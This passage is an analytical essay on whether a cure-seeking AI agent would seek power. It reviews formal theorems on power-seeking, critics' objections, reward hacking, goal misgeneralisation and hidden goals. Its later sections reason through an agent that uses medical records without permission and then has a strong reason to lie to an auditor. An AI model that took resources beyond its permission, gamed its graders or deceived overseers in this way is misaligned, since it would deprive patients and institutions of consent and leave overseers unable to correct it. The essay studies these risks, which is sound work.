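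Suppose one of the agent's best plans does nothing in the crop laboratory, and a cheap lunch there would use only resources that the plan leaves idle. Adding the lunch can't make the plan worse, since the agent gets back everything it uses and doesn't care what happens to the laboratory. So at least one of its best plans takes resources there, which shows only that the agent might take them. If the extra resources also make a better result possible somewhere the agent does care about, then every plan that leaves the laboratory alone falls short of the best, and the agent will take something.

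Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach without the region, and *v* a total it can reach with the region's resources. An agent that is indifferent to the region takes its resources whenever *v* > *u*. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If the agent values the region's best state *d* more than its worst, it still takes resources there whenever *v* > *u* + *d*.

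Suppose, as in the candidate model, that each drug candidate has a 5% chance of being the cure, and that the value of the agent's own laboratory is the chance of a cure, so that certainty is worth 1. If the agent can test twenty candidates, *u* is 0.64. If the crop laboratory's equipment would let it test fifty, *v* is 0.92. The theorem then guarantees that the agent takes resources there unless it minds what happens to that laboratory at least as much as it minds losing 0.28, or 28 percentage points, from the chance of a cure. For an agent that can already test a hundred candidates and would gain only one more, the threshold falls to about 0.0003, so even a very slight concern for the neighbours is enough that the theorem no longer applies.

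The theorem applies equally to theft and trade, since both bring in resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent would trade as long as it gained more by trading than by force. They expect trade to lose that advantage once a machine becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

An agent may also change a region it cares about. In the paper's toy world, every region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit for energy, which destroys it, or spend energy to flip one. It wants as many ones as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns nearly everything, provided there are enough zeros elsewhere to flip. In a region it does care about, it turns the zeros into ones or burns them, leaving at most one zero. An agent that valued a hospital only by the number of patients in remission might similarly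 reorganise the hospital in ways the patients hated.

Some critics reply that resources are so abundant in space that a powerful machine would ignore us. The paper argues that the machine would still have a reason to take resources here, unless taking them uses more resources than it yields. It estimates that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. But energy is the wrong resource to focus on when the goal is curing a disease. A cure for people needs human cells, medical records and volunteers, none of which are found in the asteroid belt. The agent therefore has a reason to take an interest in us, and to keep many of us alive and willing to take part in its research.

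The model leaves out most of what could go wrong for the agent. The agent knows the result of every action, can predict any rivals it has, and is not part of the world it acts on. A theft that might fail, or might lead someone to switch the agent off, is not a cheap lunch. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's investment in Aurora Biosciences was not one either, because it could have been a total loss, even though it brought a very large return.

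### Left, right or off

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count options instead of resources in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and follows whatever policy collects the most total reward. A discount rate, γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, the distant future matters almost as much as the present.

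In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter one on the right, or shut down. It can't come back from any of the three. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either for as long as it likes. The left room also has two spots, but the agent can stay in only one of them. If it steps to the other, it must step back. Shutdown is a single, permanent state.

The authors define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, take many possible reward functions, find how much reward the agent could collect from that state under each, and average the results. The reward for already being there doesn't count, because the agent can't affect it. In symbols:

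POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start. E is the average over reward functions. The fraction turns a total into an average per step.

We can compare the three choices by assuming that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1 and that the agent cares about its average reward in the long run.

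| Choice | What the agent can do afterwards | Power | Chance that this choice is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right room | Stay in either of two spots | 0.67 | 47% |
| Left room | Stay in one spot, or alternate between two | 0.58 | 29% |
| Shutdown | Nothing | 0.50 | 24% |

The power of shutdown is 0.50 because that is the average of one random number. The right room has a power of 0.67 because the agent can choose the better of two random numbers, which is two thirds on average. Going right is the most likely choice, but it is best for slightly fewer than half of the reward functions, and shutting down is best for almost a quarter.

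Those percentages depend on drawing rewards in one particular way. The theorems avoid this by comparing each reward function with all its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to the states in different orders. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions in this sense if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

The proof that more reward functions favour the right room than the left pairs each spot in the left room with one in the right room and exchanges their rewards. The agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left, so any reward function that favoured the left room favours the right room after the exchange. Each reward function that favours left is therefore matched with a different one that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right have no match, because they favour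 settling in the spot on the right where the agent can settle but can't settle in its counterpart on the left.

Shutdown is a single resting place, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will end up somewhere else for most rearrangements of its reward function. This tendency is stronger when the world has more places to settle. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player. If going left means death and going anywhere else leads to thousands of possible futures, most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's normal score.

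The paper also proves that gaining more power isn't always optimal. In one small example, moving to a position with power 3/4 is best for only a third of reward functions, while moving to a position with power 2/3 is best for the other two thirds. The more powerful position is a detour for any agent that could have reached what it wants directly. A research team would be taking a similar detour if it spent two years raising money it didn't need.

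Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover agents that behave optimally in finite worlds, whereas real learned systems rarely behave optimally and seldom observe everything relevant. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real reward functions are not chosen arbitrarily.

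### Random goals and decision trees

Rewards that add up over time fit a cure poorly, because most of its value comes at the end. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids this problem with a more general framework. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome, and each position in the tree gives it a set of lotteries to choose from.

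Tarsney then generates the agent's goal at random by giving each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The method must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any assignment of values, and the agent must care about something. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He treats this as a substantial assumption and doubts the usual argument that competition would force every capable agent to do so.

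On his simplest definition, position *t*₁ gives more power than position *t*₂ if L(*t*₁), the set of lotteries available at *t*₁, contains all of L(*t*₂) and some extra lotteries. An agent with a random goal is then more likely than not to choose *t*₁, since it can never be worse off there and for some goals it will be better off. If L(*t*₂) lies in the interior of L(*t*₁), so that the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose *t*₁, because it can do slightly better there whatever it wants. An agent that is almost certain to prefer a position will also accept a risk to reach it, if the risk is small enough.

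Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power might work roughly like this, with a lot of idealisation. Survival fits as well, and so does free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

In real choices, as he admits, one position seldom includes all the options of another. An agent that goes to work for a drug company, for example, gains the use of its laboratories but may lose the right to share data with its rivals. Tarsney proves that no way of scoring positions for power can guarantee that random agents will always tend towards the higher score.

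The choice in his proof can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and then draws evenly from the other nine. The second lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, and content with every outcome but one, should choose the first option and rule out the bad outcome, which gives it a value of 1, against about 0.92 for the second. An agent that is hard to please, and wants only one outcome, should choose the second, which gives it a 0.25 chance of getting that outcome, against about 0.11 for the first. Which option random agents tend to choose therefore depends on whether they are mostly easy or hard to please, and calling their goals random doesn't specify that.

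If an agent's only goal is to cure a disease, almost every possible outcome is a failure, because the disease remains uncured. The agent will therefore value being able to bring about one unlikely outcome more than being able to prevent a few disasters. Once we know this, we can rank all its options by the chance of a cure, and the gap in Tarsney's ranking no longer matters.

Tarsney's results predict more when an agent might gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For nearly every goal, having that power is better than nearly any other position, so an agent would decline to seek it only if its prospects were already very good or the attempt would badly set back its goal. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power is risky. Tarsney thinks instrumental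 convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave in such a world.

### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires, but he finds much less convergence. In a one-off decision, his agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. With three or more actions, some biases appear. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. This bias can be slight. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. In many decisions with several steps, the agent also tends to preserve its current desires and to prefer choices that lead to more choices later.

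He finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-preservation. The bias towards having more choices later can even favour recklessness. Suppose an agent can stop safely now or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leaves more future choices open, so the bias favours pulling the trigger.

Gallow's result differs from the other theorems partly because he allows an agent to have any attitude to how something comes about. A cure paid for with a grant and a cure paid for with stolen money are then different outcomes, and an agent with random preferences may well prefer the grant. A richer agent also doesn't have all the poorer agent's options plus some more, because being richer is part of every outcome it can reach. He argues that this is the realistic way to model choices, and criticises earlier formal work, including that of Turner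 and colleagues, for ignoring such details.

An agent whose *only* final goal is a cure values all worlds that contain one equally, no matter how the cure was found. Gallow instead assumes that an agent's random desires for different possible worlds are independent, so knowing how much it values one world doesn't help predict how much it values a nearly identical one. His results therefore don't describe this agent, although they might describe a system that cared about how the cure was found.

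Like Thorstad, he distinguishes between whether something is useful to have and whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the time matters more to him than the money would. If an agent's only goal is to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would keep you waiting. Finding a cure takes longer, so better equipment could save more time than it takes to acquire. But the agent would still have to weigh the benefit against the delay, and one with a promising drug ready for its final trial could lose months by stopping to build a bigger laboratory.

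*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow on self-preservation without relying on random desires. If a goal takes time, the goal itself implies that an agent shut down early will achieve less of it. Drug development takes years, so the point fits this case well. The paper also concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough to make a prediction. Even the direction could reverse here if a better system were waiting to take over the search, because an agent that wanted the disease cured and didn't mind who cured it would then have a reason to step aside.

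Tarsney responds to another of Gallow's complaints, that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. He agrees that his first results are mathematically elementary, but they still show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power, which is a stronger claim than that power is useful.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad calls one of his three objections to the results of Turner and colleagues *premise shifting*. The argument for catastrophe requires that agents would try to disempower humanity, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that resists shutdown is a serious danger only if it is already doing something terrible. Because power here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, seeking it is compatible with wanting to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

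This objection defeats any argument that goes straight from the theorems to a catastrophe. It is weaker against the claim that an agent seeking a cure would gather resources, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares address directly. Their model still doesn't establish how much the agent would take if it met resistance.

Thorstad discusses *threat durability*, or whether the danger would survive an easy fix. The fix replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it can do no harm. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If a defender of the argument accepts this, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much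 like being switched off. But then the number of available states doesn't determine what agents do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown also loses its support.

This is partly right, as a cure-seeking agent shows. The agent avoids both Dreamland and shutdown because neither leads to a cure. Adding Dreamland, however large, would therefore not remove any threat the agent poses. But this explanation does not depend on counting states.

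The broadest objection is the *motivational inertness* of rearranged rewards. Thorstad imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two spots on the left at 2 each, and the two on the right at 1 each. Most rearrangements of those numbers would favour staying on, but the agent shuts itself down because it acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements could matter if the agent might easily have ended up with different values, but Thorstad doubts that this is true of a capable system with reasonable training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he isn't one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that would lead him to harm her, without making him any likelier to have one of those sets of values.

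Turner and colleagues note that counting rearrangements of a reward function treats them all as equally likely, though some may be much likelier in practice. They reply that designers may still have trouble finding a reward function whose optimal policy doesn't involve a bad kind of power-seeking, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

### When the goal is a cure

None of the three objections settles the medical case, because it doesn't require counting rearrangements of the agent's goal. Some rearrangements would give an agent that wants the patients to stay ill or the laboratory to stand empty, and we can learn nothing from them about an agent that wants the cure. We can ask directly whether, and how much, resources would help the cure-seeking agent in the situations it will meet.

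Nathaniel Sharadin points out, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the candidate model, promoting the goal means raising the probability of a cure, and this determines how far the agent would go. Suppose it can either test a certain number of candidates lawfully or try to seize more resources, at the risk of being caught and shut down before it has tested any, which would leave no chance of a cure. An agent with no other concerns would accept that risk only up to a certain level.

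| Candidates it can test lawfully | Chance of a cure | Highest risk it would accept to double that number | Highest risk it would accept to make a cure certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 36% |
| 50 | 92% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The last column generously assumes that near-absolute power could guarantee a cure, so its entries are the chance that the lawful search fails, 0.95^*n*. A poorly funded agent would accept a large risk to gain that power, while a well-funded agent has little to gain and much to lose. This is the opposite of the common picture, in which an agent becomes more dangerous as it accumulates more. However, the table only covers cases where taking more is risky. If an agent could take more without risk or loss, even the one with a hundred candidates would do so, because one more test always adds some chance of a cure.

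Biology can reduce the appeal of power further. If all fifty candidates depend on one theory with a 50% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, testing them already gives the agent almost the full 50% chance of success that the theory allows. The agent would accept only about half a percent of risk for unlimited money to test similar candidates. It might accept much more for a resource that led to a different theory, such as a large new set of patient records. Knowing the goal therefore lets us predict which resource the agent would want most, which a general measure of power can't do.

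These calculations assume that the agent has no scruples and that a failed attempt harms only its own project. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that wanting some power is very different from wanting enough of it to destroy everyone else. A state may seek power and still care at least modestly about people in other countries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent that modest concern in their model as the quantity *d*. In the candidate model, an agent that already has plenty of resources needs very little of it.

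The theorems remain useful for thinking about several agents at once, because a calculation about cures alone wouldn't reveal that agents with unrelated goals may compete for the same computers. But they don't show that this competition would lead some agents to disempower others, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking agents would do so. Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Laboratory time is scarcer, but two teams can often share a dataset.

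The theorems could also matter if we are wrong about the goal. A developer knows what instruction it gave the system but is much less sure what final goal, if any, the system acquired in training. If a system had learned to value good trial reports, for example, control over the people who write them might be more useful to it than a better laboratory. But that goal is closely related to medicine, and training had a large part in producing it, so assuming that every possible goal is equally likely would be a poor way to predict what the system would do.

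## Would an advanced AI system pursue a cure at any cost?

Step 6 of the argument assumes an agent that always takes the option that best serves its final goal. If such an agent valued only a cure and could lawfully test twenty drug candidates, it would accept up to a 36% risk of ruining its project for a plan that would otherwise guarantee a cure. Critics mostly accept that money and laboratories would help with a cure, but they doubt that a real AI system would want one so badly, and care so little about anything else, that it would take those resources at other people's expense.

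### An agent with several goals

Thorstad admits that he might sometimes bend the scruples that keep him from robbing a bank, such as fairness, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. So his objection is about how far an agent would go. A system with several goals might take some things it shouldn't and still stop far short of taking everything.

Thorstad thinks a system's values would have to be badly wrong before it would disempower humanity to reach its goals. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have different goals from the ones we'd want, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two errors that would be big enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives people's loss of power far too little weight. In *rapid swamping*, it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the loss.

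The goal of curing a single disease can't outweigh an agent's other values as easily as it might seem. Suppose a guaranteed cure is worth 1 to the agent, and twenty candidates already give it a 0.64 chance of finding one. Unlimited power could then add at most 0.36. If the agent counts people losing control of their affairs as a loss greater than that, seizing control is never worthwhile. "Save as many patients as possible" sounds kinder than "cure this disease", but it could outweigh an agent's scruples much more easily, because there are always more patients to save and so the goal's value has no such limit.

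In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei objected to the power-seeking argument. He wrote that pessimists mistake a "vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. They assume that an AI model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically complex and pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from.

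Amodei still takes the danger seriously. Models do many things their makers don't intend. He expects some of that behavior to be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as systems take on longer tasks, and some of it to be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or reason its way to an extreme moral conclusion. Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so he has an interest in finding the strongest argument against building them unproven, but even his moderate version of it is not reassuring.

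In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who says that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would behave the same way as one that wanted only paperclips. Yudkowsky says people use the single-goal example because it is easier to explain.

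In the candidate model, Yudkowsky is right about some goals. Suppose an agent keeps testing drugs for a disease until one more would add less than about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a cure. It will test about fifty drugs. If it wants to cure ten diseases, it will test about five hundred and need ten times as many laboratories. Extra goals of this kind increase its need for resources.

Thorstad's other goals, such as fairness, restrain him in a way that a fondness for staples would not, because a robbery would set them back. How well such a value restrains an agent also depends on how the agent holds it. An agent that wants as much honesty in medicine as possible could lie to one hospital and use what it gains to stop fraud at a hundred others. Thorstad, by contrast, refuses to commit the robbery whatever it might pay for. An agent with limits on its own conduct would be much safer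 than one that counts its own misconduct as one small item in a total of good and bad outcomes.

Mowshowitz argues that an agent can want power without being a calculating maximiser. Someone trying to be virtuous would think it good to become more capable, and someone who followed strict moral rules would seek power within those rules. That seems right, but it supports Goal Pursuit and not the catastrophic claim, because charities and universities already seek power within such rules.

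He also expects a sufficiently advanced system to "get over" the messy psychology of today's models and act optimally. The messiness may disappear, but what counts as optimal depends on what the system values. If it values fairness, better reasoning gives it no reason to stop valuing it. Greater consistency would mostly force it to decide how much weight to give fairness when a cure is at stake.

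### One question put to GPT-4o

Thorstad also tried the cancer example on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed some sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up its research, as the machine does in Russell's story. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without causing "unnecessary harm".

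GPT-4o's response counts against one reading of Russell's story. The machine in the story follows its instruction literally, whereas GPT-4o inferred what a reasonable person would have meant. Thorstad describes GPT-4o as far from the best model, which helps his point, because a better one should understand at least as much.

The exchange is very weak evidence of what an AI agent would do. A single refusal would be unsurprising even from a model that agreed to the request half the time. You would need about 300 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that a model agrees less than 1% of the time. The model also had no tools or budget and lost nothing by refusing. Companies train chat models to refuse monstrous requests, and this was an extreme example.

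Thorstad's question also named the harmful act, giving people tumours, for the model. An agent at work has to come up with its own options, and the worrying ones may be ones that nobody thought to ask about. The list of sensible strategies is slightly better evidence because GPT-4o produced it without a hint. Giving people tumours is also not a convergent instrumental goal, so it would have been more useful to ask whether the model would keep using a hospital's records after its permission ran out if its search for a cure was nearly finished.

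Asking a more capable model has a different problem. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, whose work Thorstad discusses, point out that a system with undesirable goals may have an incentive to hide them. An untrustworthy system that was clever enough to know why we were asking would refuse to harm patients, just as a trustworthy one would, so the refusal wouldn't help us tell them apart. GPT-4o was probably not hiding anything, but its answer is little evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

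### Goals written in plain words

The most developed case for optimism relies on how people build AI agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built around language models would be much easier to make safe than earlier ones. A language agent is an AI system that uses a language model to plan and act through software tools. The designs they describe also store the agent's beliefs, desires and plans in text files, written in ordinary sentences. The model reads the files, writes a plan, and updates the beliefs as it observes what happens. In Smallville, a simulated town that researchers filled with such agents, each agent starts with a short written biography, and the program feeds its important memories to the language model, which plans the agent's next day.

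A research team could write its goal as "find a treatment for Parkinson's, and ask us before using anyone's records". The agent would interpret that sentence using what its underlying model had learned about what people mean. The team could also read the agent's written plan. By contrast, an older kind of agent learns from a numerical reward, and its goals are spread through millions of numbers that nobody can read.

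Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should cut the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by roughly a factor of ten. They start with Carlsmith's estimates for the last four steps of his argument, which assume that very capable AI arrives: 0.4 that safe systems will be much harder to build, 0.65 that some systems will seek power, 0.4 that humanity will lose all of its power, and 0.95 that this will be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 10%. Reducing the first three to 0.15, 0.5 and 0.15, for example, would lower it to about 1%.

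Those judgments depend on the plan in the file being the real cause of what the agent does. The language model that reads the file is a neural network that nobody can fully interpret. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that one such model seems to have learned the wrong goal. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, learned to be helpful from harmless questions, and later explained to someone how to steal without getting caught. An agent built on that model could have a harmless goal in its file and still get bad advice from the model.

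When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a reader asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete and how secure the language model inside them would be against attack. Competition is a serious worry in drug development. A team that reads every plan its agents make will move more slowly than one that lets its agents run overnight, and both teams may think that lives depend on speed.

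### Understanding what people want, and wanting it

Thorstad, like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, relies on language models' good grasp of morality. The usual reply is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. A competent fraudster, for example, understands the law and his victims very well. Soares makes the same point in his remark about contraception.

In a language agent, though, the model turns the written goal into a plan, so the model's understanding helps determine what the agent does. Anyone who thinks the agent will behave badly needs to explain why its plans would depart from that understanding. The two main suggestions both concern training.

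One reason an advanced AI system might pursue a cure at any cost is that training may reward results more than restraint. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of research tasks and scores each attempt by whether it finds a compound that works. On some tasks, the answer is in a locked database. An agent that stops to ask for permission scores nothing, while one that breaks in gets full marks unless the grader notices. Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so the agent could learn to break in even if it understands the rule against doing so.

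Training has gone wrong in this way in much simpler settings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing game in which it scored points by hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles round a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Another system was trained to grasp a ball, with human assessors judging its success on camera. It learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped it. Similarly, a drug-finding agent that scores points when reviewers approve its reports could learn to write reports that win approval whether or not the drugs work.

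The other suggestion is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that works well during training but badly when circumstances change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys, where collecting every key was useful. When they moved the agent to a place with many keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for. In a similar experiment, an agent learned to collect shields while monsters were attacking it, and kept collecting them in a world with no monsters.

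Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that when training rewards an agent for achieving a goal, it also rewards reliable ways of achieving it, so the agent may come to want those for their own sake. They find it disturbing that power, which helps with almost everything, could become such a goal. In medicine, data and computers could become goals in the same way. If every agent that did well in training gathered more data, the resulting system might keep gathering patient records after it had found the cure. This would look like instrumental convergence, but the system would want the data for its own sake, so finding the cure would give it no reason to stop.

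Varied training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Another agent was trained to find cheese in a maze. Its trainers usually put the cheese in the top right corner and sometimes elsewhere, but it still learned to head for the corner.

Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. A model that has read about nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore chests. He also asked GPT-4o, which called hoarding keys inefficient. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly say that language agents can reliably tell ends from means. This ability makes the crudest errors unlikely, but it doesn't help much with errors that the agent could defend. More patient records are nearly always useful to medical research, so a system that had come to want them for their own sake could give a sensible reason for every request.

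Thorstad is right that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to a system that would disempower humanity. Tarsney's account of the argument suggests why its defenders don't think they need one. In that account, agents have some default tendency to seek power, and before first using a new system, developers can't be very confident that training has removed it. If the system is powerful enough, even a small chance that the tendency remains is a serious risk. Tarsney isn't sure how hard the tendency will be to remove, and he cites the case for language agents as a reason for hope. Thorstad wants a strong argument that the disaster is likely, so the two sides disagree partly about the burden of proof.

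### Does a cure need a ruthless inventor?

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a culture clash between people who expect powerful AI systems to be ruthless and people who point out that humans and language models plainly don't have to be. Steven Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he agrees that today's language models aren't. He thinks they get their abilities almost entirely by imitating people, and that people mostly aren't ruthless either.

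Byrnes argues that a future AI system able to invent new scientific paradigms on its own must have some way of finding the rare actions that lead to success. Imitation won't take it far beyond what people have already done. The alternative is to give the system desires about the future and have it search for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes says that this kind of search is ruthless by default, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent that. It turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In a clinical trial, such a system would presumably try to get a patient's signature whether or not the patient had really consented.

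Whether Byrnes's argument applies to a cure depends on what is delaying the cure. If there are good candidates to test, a system that imitates competent scientists could do nearly all of the work. If every candidate rests on the same mistaken theory, someone has to think of a new one, and his argument has more force. Byrnes also doesn't object to ruthless programs that play chess or design chips, so he would presumably accept one that can only search through possible molecules.

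The argument may be weakest in explaining humans. People developed science with no outside help, through what Byrnes regards as the same goal-directed search, yet most scientists don't harm people to reach their goals. He attributes this restraint to evolved social instincts that AI systems would lack. A reader suggested that a system might learn those instincts by imitation and keep them as it learned to invent. Byrnes doubts it. He thinks a model that watched a thousand people spend a month learning a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics and the common mistakes, but not how to make sense of an unfamiliar subject.

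Neither of them can point to a system that settles the matter. However, another of the reader's objections has some independent support. Byrnes is confident that today's models are safe because he thinks their abilities come from imitation, but developers now also use a growing amount of reward-based training. If he is right about what that training does, the language agents of 2023 are a poor guide to later ones.

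### An agent with ordinary scruples

Much of the debate is about agents that care only about a cure or agents that would never misbehave, but real systems may fall in between. For example, an agent could share the values of many good doctors. It could be generally honest, refuse to hurt anyone, and think that other people's rules deserve respect. It could also think that curing disease matters a great deal, because people die each day that a cure is late.

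Suppose the disease kills 100,000 people a year, or about 274 a day. The agent has twenty candidates ready, which give it a 64% chance of a cure, but it must first wait a month for a committee to approve its use of some medical records. If the wait delays the cure by a month, and nobody else would find one first, each day of waiting leads to about 175 more deaths on average. That is more than 5,000 deaths over the month, and most of us would break a rule about records to save one life.

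The agent could be overconfident about its candidates, as inventors tend to be. But even if each has a 1% chance of working instead of 5%, twenty candidates give an 18% chance of a cure, and a day's delay still means about 50 more deaths. A more modest estimate of its own work therefore wouldn't be enough to stop it. The assumption about delay is much easier to challenge. If the cell cultures need six weeks to grow regardless of the committee's decision, getting the records early won't save anyone.

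The risk of discovery is a stronger restraint. Suppose the project stops for two years if anyone finds out. The agent should then compare the time it would save with the time it might lose. In the table, the agent cares about delays to patients but gives no weight to the rule itself. The second column counts only the agent's own project. In the third, the scandal stops ten equally valuable projects, including the agent's own, because hospitals no longer trust researchers with their records.

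| Time saved by breaking the rule | Highest chance of discovery it would accept, if one project stops | Highest chance it would accept, if ten projects stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 1 month | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 20% | 2.4% |

Caring about other people's patients makes the agent about ten times more careful, so the several-goals objection works well here, even for an agent that sees nothing wrong with breaking the rule. The calculation also changes if many copies of the same system are running. Suppose a thousand copies, each with its own project, take a one-month shortcut with a 0.1% chance of discovery. Each copy's shortcut looks well worth the risk by the second column, but there is a 63% chance that somebody catches at least one of them. If the developer would respond by withdrawing all thousand for two years, each project has an expected loss of about 460 days,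 for a gain of at most 30. An agent that considered what all its copies were doing would leave the records alone.

The shortcuts this agent might take would be fairly mundane. It might reuse records from a heart study for work on Parkinson's, or run its calculations on computers that another team has reserved but isn't using. It might split a large order into smaller ones to avoid needing a manager's signature, or slightly overstate an early result in a grant application. In each case nobody is obviously hurt, the people responsible would probably have agreed, and asking would take time. But some patients would refuse to share their medical records, which is partly why using them requires a committee's approval.

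The same agent would not infect volunteers or hide a side effect, because it cares about patients. It would not invent trial results, because it needs to know whether the drug works. It also would not drain the budget of a hospital that treats other people. GPT-4o's phrase "unnecessary harm" describes the agent's outlook fairly well, but the problem is that the agent itself decides which harm is necessary.

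Concealment worries me mainly as a consequence of the agent's first breach. Suppose the agent has used the records without permission and an auditor asks about it. An honest answer would stop the project for two years, which the agent estimates would lead to about 128,000 more deaths on average. The original shortcut saved about 5,000 lives. The agent's reason to lie is therefore more than twenty times as strong as its reason to break the rule was, so a scruple that was slightly too weak to prevent the breach would have to be far stronger to prevent the lie. If the agent does lie, the auditor loses the information needed to correct it.

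An agent with decent values and an urgent goal, such as curing a disease, would gather data, computing power and money, and would sometimes take them without permission. Agents with other urgent goals, such as preventing a famine, would have similar reasons to take such resources.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from giving an agent the goal of curing a disease. To disempower humanity for the sake of a cure, the agent would have to weigh the lives it might save against the wishes of eight billion people, and an agent with ordinary scruples would care a great deal about those wishes. Almost everyone wants the disease cured, so the agent can also get most of what it needs more easily by asking, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did when Robert Beall telephoned drug companies. An agent that wanted to turn hospitals into paperclips would not have this option, because nobody would be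 willing to help.

There is more reason to worry if many copies of one system do much of the world's medical research. Amodei notes that AI systems across the industry share similar training, so they may fail in similar ways. One researcher who bends the rules on data access is a problem for one ethics board, but if every copy is slightly too willing to bend them, hospitals could lose control of their records without any copy aiming for that outcome.

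## Do a narrower goal, a budget and a deadline remove the incentive?

An agent in the candidate model has an incentive to acquire resources because one more test always slightly raises the chance of a cure. Its makers could try to remove this incentive by penalizing each test, setting a sufficient chance of success, fixing a budget, or setting a deadline for the final report. Any of these can reduce the value of another test to zero, but usually only under a condition that is easy to miss.

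### Charging for each test

Suppose each candidate has an independent 5% chance of working, a cure is worth 100 times the cost of one test, and the agent orders all its tests in advance. Once it has ordered *n* tests, another raises the chance of a cure by 0.05 × 0.95^n, which is worth 5 × 0.95^n times the cost of a test. Each test up to the 32nd is worth more than it costs, and together they give an 81% chance of a cure. A 33rd would cost more than it is worth, so the agent stops at 32.

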